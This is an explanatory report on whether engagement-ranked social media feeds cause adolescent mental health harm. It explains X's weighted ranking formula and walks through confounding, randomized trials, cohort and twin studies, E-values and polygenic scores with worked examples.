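# Testing whether engagement-optimized feeds cause harm, and how much evidence regulation needs

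## Engagement-ranked feeds and the confounding objection

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when opening an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X. Early feeds were mostly chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now default to an engagement-ranked feed, which orders posts using a statistical model's predictions of what each user will click, like, share or keep watching. Heavy users of these platforms report worse mental health, on average, than light users. Whether the feeds cause any of that difference is disputed, because unhappy people may choose to scroll more.

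### How the ranking works

Platform companies want advertising revenue and returning users, but these goals don't determine which post to show a particular person next. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the industry gets around this problem by using engagement, which he defines as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. A model can learn from this score because every post yields one within seconds, whereas nobody can trace a user's decision to quit the app next year to one video. Another Knight Institute essay adds that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they sell to advertisers.

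The actions that count differ between platforms. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. According to Narayanan, Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

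X is the easiest case to describe in detail because it publishes code. Its 2023 release was the first time a major platform had disclosed its engagement formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out, and a newer version followed in August 2026, which Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. A blog walk-through of the newer code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, traces what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each candidate, a model then makes about sixty predictions about this particular user, most of them probabilities: that she will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author, report it. A separate step multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

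score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight X gives that action, and so on. The 50 best candidates advance, and 35 appear on the screen.

In the version the blog describes, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20, and a report −234. The following example has three invented posts competing for the top of one user's feed and counts only these four actions.

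| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Article on exam revision | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Insulting political post | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.353 |

The insulting post comes first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Most of its score comes from the reply term (5 × 0.06 = 0.30), and the formula gives friendly and furious replies the same weight. If the friend posted the photo five minutes ago, the article is an hour old and the insult dates from last night, a chronological feed would show the three posts in the opposite order.

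The company chooses the weights, and they matter as much as the predictions. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1 and changed nothing else, the scores would become 0.235 for the article, 0.130 for the photo and 0.113 for the insult, which would drop from first place to last. X seems to have made a similar change. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that X's former head of product said that predicted replies had contributed more than anything else to ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), and that X had since reweighted them.

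The sum is then adjusted. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%. The weights also keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of successive code releases, puts the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in December, when the weight on a like had risen to 0.708. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X's owner described new models meant to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that users read to the end. These changes complicate research, because a trial of "the algorithm" tests the version running on one platform during those weeks, and the company may have replaced it before the results appear.

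The last part of the system is a feedback loop. In *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a primer for judges, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026) describe how the platform collects data on behaviour, predicts engagement, assembles the feed and then treats the user's reactions as new data. Those data include rewatches, scrolling speed and pauses, even pauses that meant nothing. If a teenager stops on a video about dieting, for whatever reason, the platform predicts more engagement with the next one.

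### The harm claim and the objection to it

The case against these feeds starts from that loop. A system that selects for whatever holds attention doesn't factor in how the user feels afterwards, so it favors attention when the two conflict. Costello and colleagues divide the resulting harms into exposure to violent, sexual or appearance-focused material that a young person did not look for, escalation from ordinary content to more extreme versions of it, and compulsive use that interferes with sleep and schoolwork. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association, paid for their primer, and its list of harms is best read as a good statement of the plaintiffs' theory.

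Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, make the broadest version of the claim. They call a product safe if ordinary use does not substantially raise a young person's risk of mental health problems or regularly expose them to serious direct harms such as sexual extortion, and they argue that the major platforms meet neither condition. They cite figures that put ordinary use at nearly five hours a day for the average American teenager, so even a modest effect would reach millions of people. They also defend a second, harder claim, that the spread of social media contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety in many Western countries during the 2010s. The first claim could be true without the second, since a product could be harming its users today without having driven a national trend ten years ago.

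Critics reply that social media use may be merely correlated with poor mental health, a view that Haidt and Rausch attribute to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and to some researchers. The strongest version of this objection is that the correlation is real, but heavy users would look worse off than light users even if the feeds had no effect. The gap between them therefore cannot count as evidence of harm until someone shows how large it would have been without the feeds.

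Confounding, self-selection and reverse causation can each produce such a gap. A confounder affects both how much someone uses a platform and how they feel, so the two can be linked even if neither causes the other. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, because a lonely fifteen-year-old has more empty evenings for scrolling and loneliness itself lowers mood. Family conflict or an inherited tendency to anxiety could work in the same way. Self-selection is broader. People choose how much they use a platform, so heavy and light users already differ before use has any effect. Reverse causation means that the outcome drives the exposure, as when a bad month leads to more scrolling.

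Self-selection also affects what appears in the feed. Milli and colleagues observe that users decide whom to follow, so a feed full of angry posts may reflect a taste for angry accounts as well as the effect of the ranking model. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one from the same accounts controls for the choice of accounts, but users may still prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to tell the platform.

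The harm claim and the confounding objection can both be true. Low mood could lead a teenager to linger on bleak videos, the ranking model could then show her more of them, and her mood could sink further. Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, warns against arguing over whether the algorithm or the user is to blame, because many of the effects people worry about arise from the two together. The objection undermines the inference from "heavy users feel worse" to "heavy use made them feel worse by that amount".

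### What a raw comparison measures

Statisticians state the objection precisely using potential outcomes. For any teenager, Y(1) is the score she would get on a depression questionnaire if she were a heavy user, and Y(0) is the score she would get if she were a light user. The causal effect of heavy use on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she is either a heavy user or a light user, so only one of the two scores can be measured.

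What a survey can observe is the average Y(1) among heavy users and the average Y(0) among light users. To see what the difference between them contains, add and subtract a quantity that no survey can see, the average Y(0) among heavy users (the score they would have had with light use):

raw difference = [average Y(1) of heavy users − average Y(0) of heavy users] + [average Y(0) of heavy users − average Y(0) of light users]

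A survey measures only the sum of the two brackets. The first is the causal effect of heavy use on the people who are heavy users, and the second is selection bias, the gap that would exist between the two groups if everyone used the platform lightly.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 teenagers are prone to low mood. As light users, the prone teenagers would score 12 on the questionnaire and the others would score 8. Heavy users make up 70% of the prone group and 30% of the other group. Heavy use itself adds 0.5 points to anyone's score.

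The heavy users are then 350 prone teenagers and 150 others, and without heavy use they would average (350 × 12 + 150 × 8) / 500 = 10.8. The light users are 150 prone teenagers and 350 others, and they average 9.2. Heavy use raises the heavy users' average to 11.3, so a survey would find a gap of 2.1 points. Of that gap, 0.5 is harm and 1.6 is selection bias, which would remain even if heavy use had no effect. Treating the whole gap as harm would overstate the effect about fourfold.

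The usual remedy is to compare heavy and light users within the same group. Among prone teenagers, heavy users score 12.5 and light users 12, which gives the true effect of 0.5. But this works only if the researchers can tell who is prone. Suppose their screening question misclassifies one in five teenagers in each group. Comparing heavy and light users within the groups as labelled then gives a gap of about 1.6 points, more than three times the true effect, so the screening has removed only about a third of the bias. For the same reason, a survey that "controls for" earlier mental health with a few questions does not settle whether heavy use causes harm.

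Researchers can also adjust for too much. If heavy use makes teenagers sleep less and lost sleep worsens their mood, comparing only teenagers who sleep the same amount leaves out part of the harm.

Selection can also shrink or reverse the gap. The percentages in the example could be reversed, with 30% of the prone and 70% of the others being heavy users, perhaps because sociable teenagers have more friends to follow. The raw comparison would then show heavy users scoring 1.1 points better, even though heavy use still harms every one of them by 0.5 points. So the confounding objection cannot establish that the feeds are harmless.

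Reverse causation also affects the second bracket, because teenagers whose mood has just dropped join the heavy users with scores that are already high. Timing can help rule this out, since a fall in mood cannot have caused a rise in use that came before it. It helps much less with a lasting confounder such as loneliness, which can increase scrolling in March and depress mood in June.

### Random assignment, and how to read the results

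Random assignment shrinks the second bracket. If a coin toss decides who uses a platform heavily, heavy use no longer depends on loneliness, genes, last month's mood or any other trait, including those nobody has thought to measure. Chance still leaves small imbalances. Splitting the 1,000 teenagers at random into two groups of 500 would put 250 prone ones in each, give or take about 8, so the typical starting gap would be 0.13 points instead of 1.6. Larger samples shrink the gap further, and researchers can use standard statistical methods to estimate how large it is likely to be. Where researchers cannot assign use at random, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that exposes some of them and not others, such as Facebook's arrival at US colleges one campus after another.

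Participants in a randomized trial do not always follow their assignment. Suppose researchers tell a random half of a group of heavy users to cut down, and 60% of them do. Comparing those who complied with everyone else would bring back self-selection, because people who manage to cut down may already have been feeling better. It is safer to compare the two halves as assigned, whatever their members went on to do, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. If cutting down improves mood by 0.5 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.3 points. This is the effect of the instruction, and it understates the effect of cutting down. Dividing 0.3 by the compliance rate of 0.6 recovers the 0.5-point effect for those who complied, as long as the instruction affected mood only by changing use and nobody in the other half cut down because of the trial.

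Losing participants causes a related problem. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to randomly assign users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, they analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They found no significant differences between this final sample and those who dropped out. That is reassuring about measured traits, but it is a weaker guarantee than random assignment gives when no one drops out.

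Researchers use many different questionnaires, so they convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary in a population. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. If the questionnaire in the example had an SD of 5 points, the true effect of 0.5 points would be 0.1 SD and the raw gap of 2.1 points would be 0.42 SD.

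An effect of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile, a change hardly anyone would notice in a friend. Across a population, it can still matter. If clinicians count everyone more than 1.5 SD above the average as a case, shifting the bell curve by 0.1 SD raises the share of cases from 6.7% to 8.1%, an increase of about a fifth. Both descriptions are correct, and people on opposite sides of this debate tend to cite different ones.

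### Four different effects

Random assignment prevents confounding from self-selection into a treatment, but researchers still have to define the treatment, because "social media causes harm" can mean at least four things.

The access effect is the effect of having or using a platform at all, including messages from friends, strangers' comments, news, advertisements and the ranked feed. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform measure something close to this, but a teenager who leaves alone while her classmates stay and make plans on the app is in a different position from one whose whole school leaves together.

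Studies of the effect of time spent compare more use with less among people who all have access. Haidt and Rausch note that the academic studies typically examine or manipulate hours per day. Hours are easy to ask about, but they don't distinguish an evening spent messaging a cousin from one spent watching strangers' videos.

The ranking effect is the effect of engagement ranking compared with another way of ordering posts, with access held constant. Stray and colleagues' trial tests this effect, since everyone in it kept their accounts. Engagement ranking is partly meant to lengthen sessions, so a comparison that forced both groups to scroll for equally long would leave out one of the main routes to harm. The effect also depends on the alternative used. A chronological feed removes recommended posts from strangers as well as changing the order, and it still carries whatever the user's friends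 reshare.

Individual features may have their own effects. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, and notifications prompt the user to return. Costello and colleagues count both these features and the ranking as design, but a company could switch off autoplay without changing its ranking model, or change the model and keep autoplay.

Most studies measure the effect of access to a platform, often using hours of use as a proxy for access. Claims of harm, especially in lawsuits and proposals to regulate algorithms, are often about ranking, whose effect could be smaller or larger than that of access. Suppose leaving a platform lowers symptoms by 0.5 points. The ranking might cause all of that harm, or none of it if the harm comes from cruel messages that would arrive under any ordering. It could also cause more than 0.5 points of harm. If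 contact with friends lowers symptoms by 0.3 points and the ranked feed raises them by 0.8, access causes a net 0.5 points of harm, and a law that changed only the ranking would do more good than a ban.

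## Surveys and cohort studies

Most of the evidence on social media and mental health comes from questionnaires in which teenagers report how many hours a day they spend on social media and how they have been feeling. Cross-sectional surveys collect these answers once, while cohort studies collect them from the same people every year or so, so that researchers can check whether heavier use came before or after the low mood.

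### The size of the link

Researchers usually express the link as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. *Social Media Use and Internalizing Symptoms in Clinical and Community Adolescent Samples* (Fassi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 143 studies covering 1.09 million adolescents. In clinical samples, time on social media had a correlation of 0.08 with internalizing symptoms (anxiety and depression), and the figures for the general population were similar. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* summarizes earlier meta-analyses of depression alone, which found correlations from 0.11 to 0.17.

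A correlation of 0.10 means that teenagers whose use is one standard deviation above the mean have symptom scores that average 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. If researchers split a sample at the median on both measures, about 53% of the heavier users would fall in the worse half for symptoms, compared with 47% of the lighter users.

The gap looks larger when clinical raters make the diagnoses. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) used a 2017 survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in England. Those with any mental health condition reported 0.46 SD more time on social media than those without one. The gap was 0.62 SD for internalizing conditions and 0.31 SD for externalizing ones, such as conduct disorder. In *Social Media Use Is Linked to Mental Health Disorders*, the psychologist Jean Twenge (2026) converts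 the 0.62 to a correlation of 0.30, higher than any she knows of from symptom questionnaires. She also points out that the analysis did not control for sex. Girls use social media more and have more internalizing conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

These larger figures are compatible with the 0.08 because the meta-analysis tested whether use correlates with symptom severity within clinical samples, while the English survey compared adolescents with and without a condition. But depression could also keep a teenager at home with her phone, and Fassi and her co-authors say their data cannot distinguish between the two directions of causation.

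Correlations are also higher when researchers ask about "problematic use" instead of hours. The meta-analysis *Problematic Social Media Use in Adolescents and Young Adults* reports correlations of 0.27 with depressive symptoms and 0.35 with anxiety. Some of the correlation comes from the questions themselves. The widely used Bergen scale, for example, asks whether people use social media to forget their personal problems, and people with depression have more problems they want to forget. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults' depression scores correlated at 0.48 with their problematic-use scores, but at only 0.15 with the number of Instagram notifications on their phones. Compulsive use may well be harmful, but these correlations are poor evidence that feeds cause it or cause depression, because both self-reports partly measure distress.

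### Errors in self-reported hours

People are bad at estimating their own digital media use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported…*, found a correlation of only 0.38 between what people reported and what their devices recorded. Reported average use was within 5% of logged average use in three of 49 comparisons, and the other 46 split evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

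If these errors are random, they make the measured correlation weaker than the real one. In that case, if we treat the logs as true use, a correlation of 0.10 with reported hours would correspond to 0.10 / 0.38 = 0.26 with actual hours. But the errors may not be random. Depressed teenagers might judge their own scrolling harshly and report more of it, which would create a correlation even if they scrolled no more than others.

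Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, compared recalled social media time with app use logged on the phones of 495 American adolescents for three weeks. Recalled time was weakly related to internalizing symptoms (0.05 SD per SD), while logged time had no significant relationship. For externalizing symptoms, the associations were nearly the same for both measures (0.06 and 0.07). With so few participants, the significant and non-significant estimates for internalizing symptoms may not really differ, so they don't justify calling the whole link a reporting artefact. The logs also have a selection problem, because only 1,483 of 4,754 participants agreed to install the app, which yielded data only on Android phones.

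Measuring total hours also misses differences between apps. King's College London's *Study finds links between social media and loneliness depend on the app* (2025) reports that among 1,632 young British adults in a cohort study, WhatsApp use was associated with less loneliness and YouTube and Reddit use with more, while Facebook, Instagram and Twitter use was not associated with loneliness.

### Following the same people over time

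The simplest way to use a cohort is to take confounders from one year, social media use from the next and symptoms from the year after. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) did this with adolescents in Melbourne in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*. They first fitted a model to predict a participant's risk of high depressive symptoms from social media use and confounders, including earlier symptoms. They then predicted every participant's risk twice, once as if they all used social media for less than an hour a day and once as if they all used it for more than two hours. The difference between the two average risks estimates the effect of heavier use, provided the model includes every important confounder.

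The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model removes stable confounders without measuring them. It first splits each person's answers into three parts:

use in year t = average use that year + u + xₜ

symptoms in year t = average symptoms that year + s + yₜ

The terms u and s are the random intercepts, the amounts by which this person usually sits above or below the average. What remains, xₜ and yₜ, is her departure from her own usual level. If pupils average four hours a day and one girl usually reports six, her u is 2. In a year when she reports seven, her x is 1. The model then relates these departures across years:

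yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·xₜ + error

xₜ₊₁ = c·xₜ + d·yₜ + error

The coefficients a and c measure carry-over, since a bad year tends to follow a bad year. A positive b means that unusually heavy use precedes unusually high symptoms, and a positive d means that the symptoms come first. The model needs at least three waves of data. It removes the effects of anything that influences a person equally every year, such as family background, a habit of answering questionnaires gloomily, or genes whose influence stays constant.

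It can also remove harm from the estimate. If a girl scrolls for six hours a day every year and feels worse every year because of it, u and s absorb the damage, and b can be zero.

### The Manchester and Melbourne cohorts

*How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other…* (Cheng, Panayiotou et al., 2025) applied this model to pupils in Greater Manchester. Its results differed from those of the Melbourne cohort and of an American cohort that *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar et al., 2025) analysed with the same model.

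| Cohort | Ages | Comparison | Symptoms a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, 25,629 pupils | about 12 to 15 | Each pupil with her or his usual use | Girls: −0.006 SD per SD; boys: −0.034 and −0.001 |
| Melbourne, 1,195 adolescents | 12 to 19 | Over two hours a day with under one, after adjustment | 6.3 more per 100 with high depressive symptoms |
| United States, 11,876 children | about 10 to 13 | Each child with her or his usual use | 0.03 (not significant), 0.07 and 0.09 SD per SD |

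The Manchester pupils answered one question about weekday hours on social media and ten about their emotions each autumn from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, use and symptoms correlated at 0.24 among girls and 0.10 among boys. Pupils' stable levels of use and symptoms correlated at 0.27 and 0.12, so those who generally used social media more also generally felt worse. But a year of unusually heavy use did not predict more symptoms the next year. For girls, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was an increase of about 0.014 SD in symptoms per extra daily hour. Symptoms did not predict later use either.

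In *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause…*, a news article on the study, Cheng and Humphrey (2026) conclude that banning social media for under-16s is unlikely to affect mental health in the long term. This goes further than their result supports, because a ban would change a teenager's usual level of use, and the model doesn't explain the link between usual use and usual mood. The yearly surveys could also miss effects that come and go within weeks, as the researchers acknowledge.

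In Melbourne, Vijayakumar and colleagues measured social media use and depressive symptoms from 2014 to 2021, using a 13-item questionnaire for the symptoms. Using social media for more than two hours a day instead of less than one multiplied the risk of high symptoms a year later by 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.49). The estimates were largest at ages 12 to 13, with 10.8 extra cases per 100 girls and 7.2 per 100 boys, though both confidence intervals were wide. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 153 longitudinal studies, also found a stronger link with depression in early adolescence. The Melbourne study's results for anxiety were inconclusive overall, and self-harm showed no clear pattern. Almost four fifths of its participants had at least one missing answer, which the researchers filled in statistically.

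The studies probably disagree mainly because they estimate different things. The Melbourne study compares people at different levels of use, so its estimate includes any harm from years of steady heavy use, along with any confounding that the adjustment missed. The Manchester study measures effects within individuals, which excludes both. Vijayakumar and colleagues chose the Melbourne comparison because they argue that effects within individuals do not translate easily into policy for a population. Age cannot explain the disagreement, because the Manchester pupils started at the ages when the Melbourne estimates were highest.

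The American result shows that the choice of model is not the whole explanation. Those children averaged about seven minutes of social media a day at the start and 1.2 hours three years later, so a change in use often meant using it for the first time. The girls in the Manchester study already reported around four hours or more a day. Perhaps starting to use social media matters more than adding a fifth hour. But the Melbourne study doesn't fit this idea well, because one to two hours a day carried almost the same risk of depressive symptoms as less than one. The American study also relied on caregivers to report symptoms, whereas the Manchester pupils reported their own.

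Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the effect sizes. Nagata and colleagues call 0.07 and 0.09 medium effects, using benchmarks drawn from other cross-lagged studies. Cheng and colleagues cite the same benchmarks but consider anything below 0.10 probably not meaningful, which would include the American result.

### What adjustment misses and what it can hide

None of these designs removes confounding by unmeasured factors that change over time. Suppose a girl's parents separate in the spring, and the separation leads her to spend more evenings on her phone that autumn and to become depressed a year later. In the random-intercept model, the rise in her phone use would precede the rise in her symptoms, just as it would if the phone had caused them. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* warns against drawing strong causal conclusions from the model for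 this reason. The Melbourne analysis adjusts for parental support, bullying and earlier symptoms, but these were measured the year before use was, so it would also miss the separation.

Adjusting for more variables can hide harm. If heavy use causes six extra cases of depression per 100 teenagers, four of them because late-night scrolling reduces sleep, adjusting for sleep in the same year would leave only two of the six. But if insomnia came first and led teenagers to use their phones, leaving sleep out would exaggerate the harm, and researchers cannot tell from one survey which came first.

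Vijayakumar and colleagues dealt with this by using sleep from the year before, which the current year's use cannot have affected. Earlier use could still have affected it, so their estimate leaves out some of the damage that had already built up and is closer to the effect of one more year of heavy use than of a whole adolescence of it. They left same-year mental health out of their main analysis because it might be a result of use. Adding it changed the estimates little.

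### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Many researchers say nothing about confounders they did not measure. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, cite a sample of 69 papers in which 52 apparently did not discuss the problem at all. The E-value puts a number on it. It is the minimum strength that a hidden confounder would need, in its links with both use and symptoms, to explain away a result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula:

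E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The Melbourne risk ratio of 1.29 has an E-value of 1.29 + √(1.29 × 0.29) = 1.90. After adjustment for everything in the model, a hidden confounder could reduce the effect to zero only if it were at least 1.9 times as common among heavy users as among light users and multiplied the risk of high symptoms by at least 1.9. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

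Even a confounder of that strength might not explain all of the excess risk in Melbourne. If serious family conflict affected 20% of light users and 38% of heavy users, and multiplied the risk of high symptoms by 1.9, it would produce a risk ratio of (1 + 0.38 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.9) = 1.14, which is about half of the excess. Several such confounders together could account for the rest. Adjusting for earlier symptoms, bullying and parental support makes this less likely, but an inherited vulnerability that those measures capture only partly could still contribute.

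## Twin and genetic studies

Genetic confounding occurs if some genes lead people both to scroll more and to feel worse, which would link scrolling with low mood even if neither affected the other. Questionnaires are poor at measuring an inherited tendency to low mood, but researchers can estimate its role by studying twins or DNA.

### How the twin design works

Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

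They split the variation in a trait, such as time on social media, into three shares that add up to 1. A is the genetic share, or heritability. C is the share due to the environment that twins have in common, such as house rules about phones. E covers whatever makes twins in the same home differ, such as separate friends, and it also includes measurement error. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

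correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C

Subtracting one line from the other and doubling the result gives Falconer's formula:

A = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

C is then the identical-twin correlation minus A, and E is 1 minus the identical-twin correlation. *The Association Between Frequency of Social Media Use, Wellbeing, and Depressive Symptoms* (Sametoğlu, Pelt and Bartels, 2025) uses data from the Netherlands Twin Register, where time on social media correlated at 0.68 between identical twins and 0.36 between fraternal twins. These correlations give an A of 0.64, a C of 0.04 and an E of 0.32.

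The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. This assumption could fail for social media. If identical twins spend more time sending each other videos than fraternal twins do, the formula counts any resulting similarity as genetic.

Heritability is also a poor guide to how easily a behaviour can change. It measures how much of the variation between people in one population at one time is due to genetic differences. Closing every platform would still cut everyone's use to zero, whatever their genes. Heritability tends to rise when people can choose more freely. In a British twin cohort, the shared home environment explained 8% to 20% of the variation in home computer use at age 16, but none of the variation in phone and online media use at 22.

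To find out where the link between use and mood comes from, researchers correlate one twin's use with the other twin's symptoms. Suppose that use and symptoms correlate at 0.10 within the same person. One twin's use correlates with the other's symptoms at 0.08 in identical pairs and 0.05 in fraternal pairs. Falconer's formula works for these cross-twin correlations too:

genetic part = 2 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.06

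shared-environment part = 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02

non-shared part = 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02

Genes would then account for 60% of the link. If heavier use makes people feel worse, some of that effect has to appear in the part due to non-shared environment, because the twin who scrolls more should feel worse than the other.

### The Dutch and British results

The Dutch sample had 6,492 people aged 16 to 89, with an average age of 35. They reported their time on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Twitter and LinkedIn, how often they posted and how many accounts they had. Sametoğlu and colleagues estimated heritability at 72% for time spent, 54% for posting and 32% for the number of accounts. (An article from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, Amelink (2026), in *Is social media the villain or a scapegoat?*, gives the range as 36% to 72%.)

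Time on social media correlated weakly (0.07) with anxious and depressive symptoms. The researchers attributed 80% of this link to genes and 20% to the non-shared environment, so the non-shared environment accounts for a correlation of about 0.014. Genes accounted for between 87% and 99% of three links between use and wellbeing. Non-shared influences on use had no statistically significant correlation with those on wellbeing or symptoms.

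The 80% estimate is less reliable than it looks. One twin's time on social media correlated with the other's symptoms at 0.06 in identical pairs and 0.10 in fraternal pairs. A genetic link should produce the opposite pattern, and Falconer's formula gives an impossible genetic part of −0.08. Chance could easily explain this, because a correlation from the sample's 445 complete fraternal pairs has a standard error of about 0.05. The 80% comes from a model that leaves out shared environment, so any similarity between twins counts as genetic. The researchers dropped shared environment for all eight of their measures together because the simpler model fitted about as well. The same choice affects the heritability of posting, which was estimated at 54% but would be 16% based on the raw correlations of 0.53 and 0.45. It is safer to conclude that most of the small link between use and symptoms runs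 in families, through genes, upbringing or both.

Genes explained less of the link in an earlier study of British twins. In *Gene-environment correlations and genetic confounding underlying the association between media use*, Ayorech, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) studied about 4,000 pairs at around age 22. They estimated heritability at 43% for problematic phone use, 26% for online victimisation and 49% for general media use, which covered social media, gaming and phone use. Problematic phone use and online victimisation were more strongly linked to poor mental health than general media use was, and genes accounted for 38% to 62% of those stronger links. The shared environment contributed nothing, so the non-shared environment accounted for the rest. For a correlation of 0.30, the non-shared part would be between 0.11 and 0.19, about ten times what remained in the Dutch study.

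Harm from phones is only one possible source of that remainder. Like the Bergen scale, the problematic-use questions ask about symptoms of depression, in this case lost sleep and lost motivation. A twin who fills in both questionnaires on a bad day will also score higher on both.

General media use was associated with more prosocial behaviour and fewer problems with peers, and genes accounted for 80% to 88% of those associations. The researchers had first removed the variation that general use shared with problematic use and victimisation, which may be why only favourable associations remained. If a mostly genetic association meant that media use was harmless, these results would also mean that it had no benefits.

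### Identical twins who differ in use

Researchers can also compare the two twins in an identical pair when one uses screens more. This holds constant their genes and everything else they share, including their parents, home and neighbourhood.

In the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, light users scored 12 if they were prone to low mood and 8 if they were not. Heavy use added 0.5 points, but the raw gap between heavy and light users was 2.1. If proneness is entirely inherited, identical twins are either both prone or both not. When only one twin is a heavy user, the heavy and light users score 12.5 and 12 in prone pairs, and 8.5 and 8 in the other pairs. The difference within every such pair is 0.5 points, the true effect.

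But something must have made the twins differ in use, and it may also have affected their mood. Suppose that in one pair in five, one twin fell out with her friends, which raised her score by 4 points and led her to spend her evenings online. The average difference within pairs would then be 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3 points, most of it due to the lost friendships. Such differences in friendship are common. For *Do MZ twins have discordant experiences of friendship?*, Asbury, Moran and Plomin (2017) collected accounts from 497 families with adolescent identical twins, and 23% described differences in the twins' peer relationships, including bullying or rejection of one twin.

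*Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* (Gong, Frans and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on about 22,000 Swedish twins followed from age 9. At 18, those who spent more than six hours a day at weekends on games, chat, blogs and browsing had more depressive symptoms than those who spent two hours or less, after adjustment for earlier symptoms. The gap was 0.30 SD in the whole sample, 0.26 SD within fraternal pairs and 0.24 SD within identical pairs (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.43). If genes explained the whole gap, it should have disappeared within identical pairs.

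Even the small drop from 0.30 to 0.24 may not be genetic. Comparing twins magnifies reporting errors because it removes the real similarities in their use but not the errors. If 80% of the variation in reported hours is real and identical twins' reports correlate at 0.5, about what Gong and colleagues found at age 18, then error makes up 20% of the variation between people but 40% of the variation within pairs. That alone would shrink an estimate of 0.30 to about 0.23. The interval also runs from almost no effect to one larger than the original gap.

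The timing also gives some support to a causal reading. Heavy use at 18 predicted depressive symptoms at 24. The gap was 0.29 to 0.35 SD in the whole sample and 0.19 SD within twin pairs of both kinds. Earlier symptoms predicted slightly heavier use later, so some reverse causation is also possible. The Swedish study is the best evidence in this group that genes do not explain the whole link, but it measured gaming and browsing along with social media, and it began collecting data in 2004, before smartphones were common.

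### Polygenic scores

Researchers can also look for genetic confounding in people who have no twin, by using their DNA. They begin with a genome-wide association study, which tests millions of genetic variants in a large sample to see which are slightly more common among people with, say, depression. They can then calculate a polygenic score for anyone else by adding up the variants that person carries:

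score = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the number of copies of the first variant (0, 1 or 2), and b₁ is the strength of its association with depression in the earlier study.

In *The phenotypic and genetic relationship between adolescent mental health and time spent*, Frei, Frei and colleagues (2025) found that genetic scores for depression, anorexia, ADHD and autism were associated with screen use among 23,790 Norwegians aged 14 to 16. They attributed "a substantial proportion" of the links between screen use and mental health to genetic confounding. Adolescents who spent three to four hours a day or more on social media, games or television were more likely to have been diagnosed with depression, an anxiety or stress-related disorder, or ADHD. But those who hardly used social media also had more diagnoses, especially of autism and related conditions. A single correlation between hours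 and symptoms would hide this pattern, because the higher risks at low and high use would partly cancel out.

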